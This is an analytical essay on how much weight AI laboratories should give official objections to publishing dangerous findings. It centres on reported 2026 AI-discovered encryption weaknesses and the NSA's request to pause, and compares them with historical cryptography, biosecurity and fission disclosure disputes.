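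Inman says the review lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. In 1982, Wallerstein suggested that the review worked because the field was so small, with a few dozen researchers who mostly knew each other and fewer than 100 papers a year.

### What open cryptography gave the public

The research that worried the NSA now protects online banking, private messages and software updates, and might have done none of this if it had stayed secret. Mathematicians at Britain's GCHQ had worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption by 1974, but the work was classified until 1997. According to Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, they did not see that the ideas could solve the problem of distributing keys, and they did not think of digital signatures. Businesses have an obvious need for both, but people protecting a military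 did not see it.

Inman's fears came true more slowly than he expected. He recalled that few people outside governments wanted strong encryption at first, so the NSA lost less foreign intelligence than it had projected. He has said that he would now ask how quickly researchers could make their systems available, and he cites the theft of F-35 fighter designs as an example of the harm weak civilian security can cause.

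Hellman has also criticised himself, recalling that in the heat of the dispute he decided to forget about what was right and go for the greatest impact. He would still have done most of what he did, but he thinks he could have reasoned his way into something as bad as nuclear weapons.

Officials often told critics that the public would agree with the government if it knew the secrets. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, tested this claim in a 1996 study of encryption policy. Thirteen of the study committee's sixteen members had security clearances, and the committee found that classified information was not relevant to the policy debate (CDT, *NRC Report Calls Admin Crypto Policy Into Question*, 1996). It also found that the government's export restrictions were hurting the domestic market.

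### From June to 30 November 2026

The federal government was already replacing its encryption, out of concern about quantum computers, before the AI companies' findings became public. President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 on 22 June to speed up the change. Two days later, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) told departments how to carry it out. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), adds that foreign spies may be storing encrypted data now to read later.

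Private talks reportedly began that summer. VandeHei writes, without naming sources, that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. He says the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, repeats the claim and says The Next Web has not verified it. The companies have never said this publicly.

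The account of the NSA's request to pause also relies on unnamed sources. According to the *New York Times* report of 3 December, as Faisal relays it, the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". It is unclear whether he was responding to the NSA or had reached the same view himself.

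According to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, rumours started on 25 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the laboratories were holding back major results. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* (2026) recounts that by the weekend people were speculating that AI had broken RSA-2048. On 30 November Anthropic published its theoretical papers on lattices, which outside experts had reviewed and which posed no practical danger. Many people assumed these papers were all there was to the rumours.

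### The two statements of 2 December

On Wednesday 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption currently in use. It said the discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, and told operators of military and intelligence networks to speed up their migration immediately. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

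The same day, the NSA said in a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The two statements can both be true, because a weakness might be impractical to exploit today and still become serious within a few years. The joint wording also allows for a threat that is immediate but narrow.

The agencies did not name the affected systems, and their joint statement contained no deadlines or technical requirements, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). A bank that read it could not tell which of its systems to replace first. But the NSA published separate guidance on migration, which would help the bank start without knowing what the companies had found.

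Other evidence supports the warning. That evening eight large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to migrate. According to Associated Press' *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal". Cloudflare then promised to migrate all its products and internal systems by 2027. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said on the record that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate danger.

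CNA (2026) reports that on 3 December the White House repeated its reassurance after a meeting with AI companies. On 4 December Faisal relayed another reassurance from the *Financial Times*, in which two unnamed people said the findings did not compromise RSA-2048.

### What the companies disclosed on 5 December

In a joint statement that Saturday, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and are not an immediate threat to the public.

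They did not name the affected systems and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people attack widely used encryption.

Outsiders cannot check the mathematics, but they can look at what the companies are doing. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Moving early is expensive and disruptive, so the plan to do so is better evidence that they believe in the danger than their words alone.

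The statement does not mention a request to pause. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) infers that the companies are still running encryption tests. It quotes a line about slowing research, but the companies were passing on an argument by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. The companies also wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. A company could continue such tests and still have stopped the specific work that worried the NSA. VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company paused.

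### The case for withholding the findings

Organisations need years to replace their encryption because it is built into things such as software, bank cards and factory equipment. Federal policy gave national security systems until 2035 to finish, according to Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. If the companies published their methods now, attackers could start work long before most defenders had finished.

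Withholding research also protects messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Migrating to new encryption cannot protect a diplomatic cable stolen last year. If the cable has to stay secret for ten years, nobody who holds it can be allowed to get a working method of decrypting it before then.

The main argument for going further and pausing the research is the risk of theft. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Constantin cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic remain vulnerable to state hackers. A thief cannot steal a method that nobody has found, and a small team is easier to guard than a whole research department.

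### Goldwasser's case for continuing

Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts much of the case for secrecy. She welcomes closer coordination with security agencies and thinks researchers should disclose dangerous findings responsibly, especially when defenders need time. But she opposes slowing down discovery itself. People come to trust encryption when it survives attempts to break it, and she does not believe that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery.

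She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, as the article discloses. Her company could gain from more interest in cryptography, but most cryptographers would accept her description of how the field works.

A recent example supports her. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, showed that an ordinary computer could break the encryption method SIKE in about an hour. NIST was considering SIKE as a future standard, and governments and companies might have adopted it if the two had kept the attack secret. But few people were using SIKE yet, so publishing the attack did little harm. The 2026 findings concern encryption already in use, so the example is a stronger argument for continuing that research than for publishing it.

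The choice between a pause and continued research depends partly on how much the research helps defenders. Suppose that more work would soon reveal a worse weakness, and that a hostile government has a 5 per cent chance each month of finding it independently. If American companies find it first, the same government has a further 3 per cent chance each month of stealing it from them. Suppose also that migration takes 12 months, but that defenders who knew about the weakness could finish in seven.

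| Choice | Months exposed | Chance that the hostile government gets the method first |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the research | 12 | 46% |
| Continue, with no faster migration | 12 | 63% |
| Continue, with faster migration | 7 | 44% |

These numbers are invented. With them, continuing is safer only if it cuts the migration to less than about seven and a half months. A company with better security or more capable foreign rivals would have more reason to continue.

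Goldwasser's argument is strongest on rediscovery. Two companies separately found weaknesses within the same few months, although they have not said whether the weaknesses were the same. Both companies have some of the best models in the world, so others may need longer. A pause could still provide a few useful months, but I would not count on it to provide the decade that some systems may need to migrate.

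### How the two episodes compare

| | 1977–1989 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers had | New ways to protect messages | Weaknesses in existing protection |
| Who held the knowledge | The NSA knew codebreaking; academics knew what civilians needed | The companies knew the findings; the NSA knew most about exposed government systems |
| Who could rediscover it | A few dozen academics, and GCHQ already had | At least two companies; the number of others is unknown |
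| What refusal might have cost | Prosecution, grants or NSA contracts | Export controls, lost contracts or slower approvals |

The most important difference is that publishing Hellman's work gave everyone better protection, while publishing the 2026 findings would expose people who had not yet changed their encryption. The NSA objected to Hellman's work because some of the people it protected were the agency's targets. A researcher who remembers only that the NSA was wrong about Hellman could draw the wrong lesson from that dispute.

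The agency's interests have changed too. In the 1970s it wanted to keep strong encryption scarce so that it could go on spying. In December 2026 it told everyone to adopt stronger encryption, which will eventually close weaknesses it could have exploited. This makes its warning more believable. The reported request is harder to interpret, because a small team in close touch with the NSA would suit both the agency's missions.

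Knowledge was also easier to spread in the 1970s, when an academic needed only a pencil and an interest in the subject to work on encryption. The 2026 findings came from unreleased models that few organisations can build, which makes secrecy more practical for now. But any company that trains a comparable model may be able to repeat the work with a small staff.

Hellman refused to stop and was not punished. To punish him, the government would have had to win a trial with a weak legal case against a defendant the newspapers supported. An AI company has more to lose than Hellman did, and less protection. No law clearly lets an agency order a company to stop doing mathematics, but the Commerce Department had shown in June that it could take two of Anthropic's models offline in an evening. Neither company has said whether it agreed to the NSA's request.

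## How much weight an official objection deserves

Deference means giving someone else's judgment more weight than one's own reasons alone would support. A laboratory defers to an official if it holds back a result that it would have published on its own evidence. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. Officials know relevant things that researchers do not.
2. Officials aim at the public good.
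3. One researcher's mistake can harm everyone.
4. Withholding a dangerous result prevents the harm, or at least delays it.
5. Researchers should therefore follow an official objection.

The argument leaves out what the public would lose if the laboratory withheld its results. Even if all four premises are true, the laboratory should follow the objection only if the harm avoided is greater than the benefit lost. Each premise is also true of only some results.

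### What officials can add

In 2001 Australian scientists published an accidental discovery. They had been trying to make an infectious contraceptive for mice, which periodically overrun parts of the country, and had added a single gene to a mild mousepox virus. The altered virus killed both naturally resistant and vaccinated mice. Anyone with a sample of smallpox might be able to use the same technique to get around the human vaccine.

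*Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007) uses this case to show what scientists cannot judge. Microbiologists could say whether the technique was likely to work on smallpox, and public health experts could estimate how far an outbreak would spread. Neither group knew whether terrorists could obtain the virus, which officially exists in only two laboratories, or had the skill and desire to alter it. Details about old Soviet weapons stocks, for example, were classified.

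An official who had seen those details could have told the scientists something new. The Commerce Department's objection to Fable 5 was different, because it concerned a jailbreak that Anthropic could test for itself. A developer that has already weighed a piece of evidence should not count it again because an official repeats it. With the 2026 encryption findings, the NSA could add most by explaining which systems were exposed and who was likely to attack them.

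### When an objection is not about public safety

Officials who fear blame may object too often, and some objections have little to do with safety. Evans and colleagues cite officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency who tried in 2003 to suppress data on past temperatures and the human causes of climate change because the data supported government action.

Their proposed safeguard comes from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. A government may restrict information to prevent dangers that all reasonable people recognise, such as the spread of bomb-making instructions, but not to prevent "dangers" that exist only from one political standpoint. A warning that a paper would help people attack hospitals passes this test, but a complaint that it would embarrass the administration does not.

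The test also protects research that might otherwise never be done. Scientists who cannot predict what officials will call dangerous may avoid a whole subject, including its harmless parts.

### How an objection changes the odds

An official's knowledge and incentives both affect how often they object. An official who understands the subject will object to most dangerous results, and one who fears blame will also object to many harmless ones.

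Suppose a laboratory thinks its result has a 10 per cent chance of causing serious harm. Out of 1,000 results like this one, 100 would be dangerous and 900 harmless. The table compares two officials who each object to 80 per cent of dangerous results. The cautious official also objects to 40 per cent of harmless results, and the selective official to 10 per cent.

| | Cautious official | Selective official |
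|---|---|---|
| Objections to dangerous results | 80 | 80 |
| Objections to harmless results | 360 | 90 |
| Chance of harm after an objection | 80/440 = 18% | 80/170 = 47% |
| Chance of harm if the official does not object | 20/560 = 4% | 20/830 = 2% |

In general, if *p* is the laboratory's first estimate, *s* the share of dangerous results the official objects to and *f* the share of harmless ones, the chance of harm after an objection is:

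*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If publishing a dangerous result would do three times as much damage as withholding a harmless one, the laboratory should withhold any result with more than a 25 per cent chance of being dangerous. By that rule, it should publish despite an objection from the cautious official but withhold if the selective official objects. Both officials are equally good at spotting danger, so their objections deserve different weight only because the cautious official raises more false alarms.

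The cautious official's silence is more informative than an objection, because an objection doubles the odds that the result is dangerous, while silence cuts them to a third. A laboratory that consults such an official only to look for problems may overlook this reassurance. But silence counts only if the official has examined the result, so an understaffed agency that never replies has given no opinion.

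The laboratory's first estimate matters as well. If it had started at 1 per cent, as it might for an ordinary paper, an objection from the cautious official would raise the chance to 2 per cent, and one from the selective official would raise it to about 7 per cent. Even a chance that small might justify waiting if the possible harm were enormous.

A second objection adds evidence only if the second official judged the matter separately. Two independent objections from officials as cautious as the one in the table would raise the estimated chance of harm from 10 to about 31 per cent. If the second official is just repeating the first, the estimate stays at 18 per cent, the same as after one objection. Agencies that issue a joint statement may have reached the same view separately, or most of them may have relied on one agency's experts.

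Nobody can measure these rates exactly, because when officials suppress a harmless result, people rarely find out that it was harmless. A laboratory can still learn something from how often an official objects overall. The cautious official objects to 44 per cent of all results and the selective one to 17 per cent. By its own account, the NSA approved about 93 per cent of the cryptography papers it received, so its objections were rare enough to deserve attention. A lack of objection deserved less weight, because its reviewers had missed RSA. The government has withheld its records of the 2026 AI reviews, so developers cannot calculate a comparable figure for those reviews.

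### The unilateralist's curse

Several laboratories may hold the same dangerous result, and it takes only one of them to publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each member of a group can decide alone to take a step that affects everyone. If the step is a bad idea, it will still happen as soon as one member mistakes it for a good one.

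If each of *N* holders has a chance *p* of publishing wrongly, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With five holders and a 10 per cent chance each, this is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. With ten holders it is 65 per cent.

Nobody in this example has to be selfish or reckless. Some holders will overestimate the value of publishing and others will underestimate it, but the most optimistic one decides what happens. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

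A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding less, and a researcher can likewise require a larger estimated benefit before publishing. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much larger for a simple case in which the typical error is 1. A sole holder can publish whenever the estimated value is above zero. With two holders, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, about 1.

The holders could also share their evidence, or vote and obey the result. The paper's slogan for voting is "comply in action, defy in thought", since a member who loses the vote can still believe the majority is wrong.

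Any rule that gives the decision to one member would remove the extra risk. In the paper's example, the tallest person decides. With five holders, this rule would cut the chance of a wrongful publication from 41 per cent back to 10, although height has nothing to do with judgment. The curse is therefore a reason for the holders to decide together, but it doesn't show that officials judge better than they do. Either an official or a committee of scientists could make the decision for all of them.

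In 1974, American microbiologists agreed, without an official's intervention, to pause research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause lasted until February 1975, when attendees at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines.

Deferring to officials works less well when the laboratories that could publish a result are in different countries. If each laboratory follows its own government, the most permissive government decides for everyone, and the unilateralist's curse reappears among nations. An American official's objection can stop a wrongful publication only if the other laboratories are American or the foreign ones choose to follow it.

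### Whether unilateral action has been harmful

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support the case for holding back. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissenters whose contemporaries would have stopped them. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online forum post, uses this admission against their paper.

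The paper offers several replies. People may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. Past scholars may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence, but science now rewards originality, so this may no longer be true. Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public as well as people with security clearances.

That last reply is hard to apply to secret research, because the people who would benefit from publication cannot vote on a finding they have not heard of. Officials may claim to represent them, but in Ellsberg's case the officials were the people he wanted to expose. An agency's objection deserves less weight if publication would reveal its own mistakes.

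In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but thinks existing institutions often keep the problem under control. He describes a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug but also indicates possible side effects. The researcher should pass the drug on to the next stage of development, because later tests exist to catch such dangers.

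Later checks are also possible with a paid AI service, but not with published weights. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he expected future AI to combine all three.

### When several agencies can object

The curse can also stop work that ought to go ahead. Any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto most resolutions, so one mistaken member can block a good one. The same mathematics applies to publication. If five agencies each wrongly object to 10 per cent of harmless results, and a laboratory drops any result that even one of them opposes, it will drop 41 per cent of its harmless results. If the agencies were as cautious as the first official in the earlier table, it would drop 92 per cent.

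A laboratory that treats every objection as final gives each agency a veto that the law may not provide. Armstrong notes that when many people can each block a project, they should raise their estimates of its benefit.

Extra reviewers also catch more dangerous results. The table assumes that each agency objects to 80 per cent of dangerous results and 10 per cent of harmless ones, and that the agencies make their mistakes independently.

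| When the laboratory withholds a result | Harmless results withheld | Dangerous results withheld |
|---|---|---|
| A single agency reviews it and objects | 10% | 80% |
| Any one of five agencies objects | 41% | More than 99.9% |
| At least three of five agencies object | 1% | 94% |

Requiring a majority does better in both columns than relying on one agency. Real agencies share evidence and worry about the same headlines, so the improvement would be smaller. A majority can also be wrong when one agency has secret evidence that the others lack. If the NSA alone knows that a foreign service is about to use a method, four uninformed agencies should not outvote it.

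Commerce Secretary Lutnick reportedly wanted extra sign-offs for GPT-5.6. Each one gave the government another chance to find a fault or make a mistake, and improved the review only if the added agency knew something new.

### How long a secret lasts

In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms might produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he vowed to tell nobody, though he correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. After war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which led to the British bomb project. His silence could not have kept the idea from other physicists for long.

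In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley argue that an AI laboratory's decision not to publish may delay similar work by only a few months or years. They therefore suggest asking what protection people could put in place during the delay. News leaks can shorten it further.

The value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders can act. The table shows the chance that nobody else finds a method before defenders are ready, for different monthly chances of rediscovery.

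| Monthly chance of rediscovery | Defenders need 3 months | Defenders need 12 months | Defenders need 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 78% | 30% |
| 5% | 86% | 54% | 5% |
| 20% | 51% | 7% | Almost zero |

These figures assume the monthly chance stays the same. In AI it may rise as more laboratories acquire models capable of making the discovery. A request to wait three months for a software repair is therefore much easier to justify than a request to stay silent until every organisation has replaced its equipment.

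In 2014, biologists withheld the genetic sequence of a newly found form of botulinum toxin because it had no known antitoxin. Evans and colleagues recount that the sequence was published in June 2015, after tests had shown that an existing antitoxin worked. This kind of objection is easier to accept because it is clear what would resolve it. Official concern about a training method that improves every model might never end, since no fix comparable to an antitoxin or a software patch would make the method safe.

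Evans and colleagues also argue that imperfect secrecy can be worthwhile. If a finding could lead to billions of deaths, a government could be right to withhold it even with only a limited chance of containing it. This is a good answer to the claim that rediscovery makes all secrecy pointless. But it applies to very few results, and an official who relies on it should be able to describe how the catastrophe would happen.

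Ian Ramshaw, one of the mousepox researchers, thought it was already too late for censorship because the scientific literature contained more than enough dangerous information. Miller and Selgelid reply that a would-be attacker may not notice what an obscure paper makes possible. Someone who collected such papers into a book and explained how to use them could do harm without revealing anything new. An official might reasonably object to an AI tool that collected published hacking methods and explained how to use them.

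They also distinguish findings that people could use directly for harm from those that would need much more research first. The mousepox technique belongs to the first group, while an early paper on suppressing immune responses, written to help prevent transplant rejection, belongs to the second. An objection to a directly usable method should count for more, because publication would leave less time to prepare.

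### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

How rediscovery should affect the decision to publish depends on who makes the discovery. Withholding a paper gains a little time at most if a rival laboratory is about to publish the same method. If a hostile intelligence service has already found the method and is using it secretly, withholding mainly keeps defenders from learning about it.

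*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes the factors that determine whether publication will be more useful to attackers or defenders. Two of them are whether an adequate defence is possible and whether people outside the scientific community would discover the knowledge independently. Which side benefits more varies from one field to another.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" argues that AI researchers have borrowed too readily from computer security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but nobody can assume the same of AI research. With fake video, for example, there may be no single product to repair.

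This affects how much weight an official's experience deserves. An official who has spent a career handling software flaws may expect a patch within weeks, and so may worry too little about a method that no patch can stop. The same official could worry too much about a flaw that every affected company has already fixed. Shevlane and Dafoe want the AI community to learn from many neighbouring fields and then make a policy that fits its own problems.

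Withholding research has a downside even when it works. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that it could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over advances in AI. If officials ask a company to keep a method secret, competitors and universities lose access to it while the company keeps using it. An objection that also required the company to stop using the method would be better evidence of serious concern, although it might prevent beneficial defensive uses.

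### Who should have the final decision

Some scientists believe they need not consider how others will use their work, a view that Douglas (2014) calls scientific isolationism in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*. On this view, most official objections are irrelevant to researchers, who can leave misuse to the police and the government. This makes sense only if they can still prevent misuse after publication, and nobody can do so reliably once a dangerous method is available to everyone.

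For biology, Miller and Selgelid compare five ways of dividing the decisions.

| Who has authority | How it works | Strongest case | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual scientists and editors | They decide what to study and publish, with no new rules | The people closest to the work keep their freedom | They lack security information and gain from publishing |
| Institutions | Committees can stop experiments, and the government sets rules on physical safety | It improves safety with little loss of academic freedom | Without licences or checks on staff, dangerous materials may reach the wrong people |
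| Institutions and government together | The government adds compulsory licences, staff checks and training | It controls dangerous materials without censoring papers | Training does not give scientists classified information or remove the pressure to publish |
| An independent authority | Scientists, ethicists and security experts with clearances can forbid experiments or publication | It combines the relevant knowledge and reduces conflicts of interest | Scientists may avoid important subjects for fear that they will not be allowed to publish |
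| The government | Officials can overrule everyone else | The government has the best security information and is responsible for public safety | It tends to overvalue security and extend its own control |

The first three arrangements differ in how they protect laboratories, but all of them let university researchers and editors decide what to publish. Companies and government laboratories decide for themselves under the second and third. Only an independent authority or the government could forbid a university author to publish.

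Miller and Selgelid reject leaving every decision to individual scientists because that ignores the security threat, and they reject full government control because it gives too little weight to free inquiry. They also reject control by institutions alone, since adding government licences and training would make it safer with little downside. They find no decisive reason to choose between the two remaining options, the mixed system and the independent authority. They therefore leave open the question that matters most here, whether anyone should be able to overrule an author.

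Licences are harder to apply to AI than to biology. A government can control who holds a smallpox sample, and to some extent who has enough computing power to train a large model. But licensing computing power would not stop somebody from using a published method on a computer they already own. The mixed system therefore protects less in AI, which strengthens the case for an independent authority to review the few papers that could do great damage.

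Such an authority would need protection from the agencies it advised or overruled. The National Institutes of Health coordinated the US biosecurity board that advised on the H5N1 papers, and also funded some of the research the board reviewed. In 2014 the institutes dismissed the board's original members, just as concern about the safety of such experiments was growing. Evans and colleagues want reviewers to be more independent of politicians and funders. They also suggest requiring the most intrusive restrictions to serve a compelling purpose, go no further than that purpose requires and be the least restrictive means available.

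AI researchers have disagreed about whether they want prior review at all. Leibowicz and colleagues asked a small, unscientific sample of 20 after a dinner where participants had acted as a company's review panel. Some preferred openness in almost all cases, some thought a review before publication might be useful, and others wanted to share results within trusted groups. They agreed that any restrictions should follow common standards instead of each organisation's own rules. Common standards would also help with the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic laboratory would no longer decide for the rest.

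## How to consult officials about a risky result

No independent authority reviews AI papers, so researchers who want an official's opinion have to arrange it themselves. They decide whom to tell first, how much to send, what to ask and how long to wait. Computer security researchers have a settled routine for warning people about a dangerous finding, and physicists and cryptographers have run their own reviews.

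### Coordinated disclosure and where it fails

In coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a software flaw privately warns the software's maker and usually sets a deadline for publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the maker releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports from finders to makers, normally allows 45 days.

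The private notice gives defenders a head start, and the deadline discourages the maker from ignoring the report. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that in October 2026 an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, and that the developers released patches before anyone disclosed the bug.

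The routine works only if somebody can repair the flaw within a few months, which rules out training methods and most weaknesses in common encryption algorithms. Thousands of companies would have to replace such an algorithm in their own products, and warning them all privately would in effect publish the weakness.

Even advice about defence can reveal a secret. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators in its December guidance to remove several encryption methods, without saying that anyone had weakened them. According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred from the list that the secret finding might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Neither the agencies nor the companies have confirmed this, but an attacker could make the same guess.

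For results like these, a researcher can delay publication until a protective step is complete, such as the main web browsers changing their encryption, and set a date to reconsider in case that never happens. Researchers have less reason to wait when nobody depends on the flawed system. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack, with demonstration code, that halved the effective key size of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the next day, according to Coin Insider.

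### The physicists' committee of 1940

In early 1939 physicists realised that a splitting uranium nucleus might release enough neutrons to split others. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, asked colleagues to stop publishing on the subject. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its neutron measurements anyway, and most others kept publishing too.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin tried again in April 1940, when he proposed a committee at the National Research Council. Journal editors sent Breit papers on fission that they were unsure about publishing. He circulated them to five colleagues and told the editors whether to publish. The Smyth Report of 1945, the government's own history of the bomb project, describes the arrangement as purely voluntary and very successful in preventing publication. Authors went years without credit for the withheld papers.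 Louis Turner of Princeton, for example, wrote a paper in 1940 on getting atomic energy from the common form of uranium, and it did not appear until 1946.

Officials took part in the review. One of Breit's five colleagues, Lyman Briggs, ran the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) and headed the government's uranium committee. The panel therefore knew both the physics and some of the government's plans. AI researchers would struggle to find that combination in one office today.

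Breit's panel could keep fission results out of print, but outsiders could still see that physicists had stopped publishing them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from Western journals and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

### The lattice papers of November 2026

According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), Anthropic sent drafts of its lattice papers to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published them on 30 November. Several of the cryptographers belonged to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which advises on how to disclose a break in encryption. CIRG's 21 listed members serve in a personal capacity. The group published its own assessment on the same day as the papers.

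The most worrying paper concerned two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both use lattices built from *k* blocks of size *n*, with a regular structure that makes them efficient. For a fixed *k*, the time Anthropic's quantum algorithm needs grows roughly as *n*^(log *n*), while the time needed for earlier attacks grew exponentially. If we ignore constants, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would multiply the attacker's work by about 131,000 under the new method and by 2^256, a 78-digit number, under an exponential one.

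The standards, however, keep *n* at 256 and add blocks to increase security. At those sizes the new attack is much slower than the old ones. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older encryption with far less effort.

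The review therefore gave readers both the mathematics and a warning against overreacting to it. A company that read only the headline might have stopped its migration and stayed on weaker encryption.

Officials had the drafts for two weeks, but no published account describes what they did with them or whether they asked for changes. The public verdict came from the scientists, whose group is limited as an independent check because some members also work for companies that sell or depend on encryption. Otto (2026) notes in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group's website does not explain how it chooses cases or whether it has any formal authority.

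The review communicated badly with the public. Rumours had been spreading for days when Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the group's website on 29 November. The site promised a statement, which many people took as a sign of disaster. Weis then had to explain that the group was independent and that he had not meant to announce anything. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft. He asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left "random folks like me" to reassure people.

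### Before contacting an official

A researcher should first make sure the result is right. Coin Insider reports that Anthropic's model Claude took about a week to devise an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a standard cipher, and that two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident in it. If they had called an agency after the first week, officials might have made plans based on an unchecked result that could have been wrong.

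Before consulting officials, the researcher should also write down an estimate of the danger and the benefit. Without one, the researcher can't work out how far a cautious official's objection should change their view. A written record also helps because people tend to remember having agreed all along with whatever they were later told.

A lawyer should see the result before any official does. *The Progressive* asked the Department of Energy to check an article for accuracy, and the government obtained an injunction against publishing it. A lawyer can check whether a statute, a contract or a patent application already restricts the work, and whether showing unpublished code to a foreign colleague needs an export licence.

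### Whom to tell first

Researchers should first contact whoever can reduce the harm, often the maker of the affected product. An official may have no power to fix the problem and would then have to pass the message on. If the official works for an agency that also spies, such as the NSA, the researcher should tell the maker or CISA at the same time so that the agency cannot keep the flaw secret for its own use.

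The right contact also depends on who the researcher is.

| Researcher | Position | Sensible first contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Large US laboratory | Has lawyers and often a testing agreement, but also contracts it could lose | The maker, its usual contact at CAISI, and CISA if infrastructure is at risk |
| US university group | Has university lawyers, but seldom anyone with a security clearance | The maker or an outside specialist, then NIST or CISA |
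| Lone author | Has no lawyer or contacts, and is easy to ignore or frighten | The CERT Coordination Center, which takes reports from anyone, and a digital-rights group for legal advice |
| Researcher outside the US | Answers to a different government | The maker and the national cyber agency, such as Britain's NCSC |

A lone author gains a lot from a respected ally. A senior co-author could shield an unknown researcher, as Hellman shielded his students in 1977, and officials are more likely to answer a professor's email.

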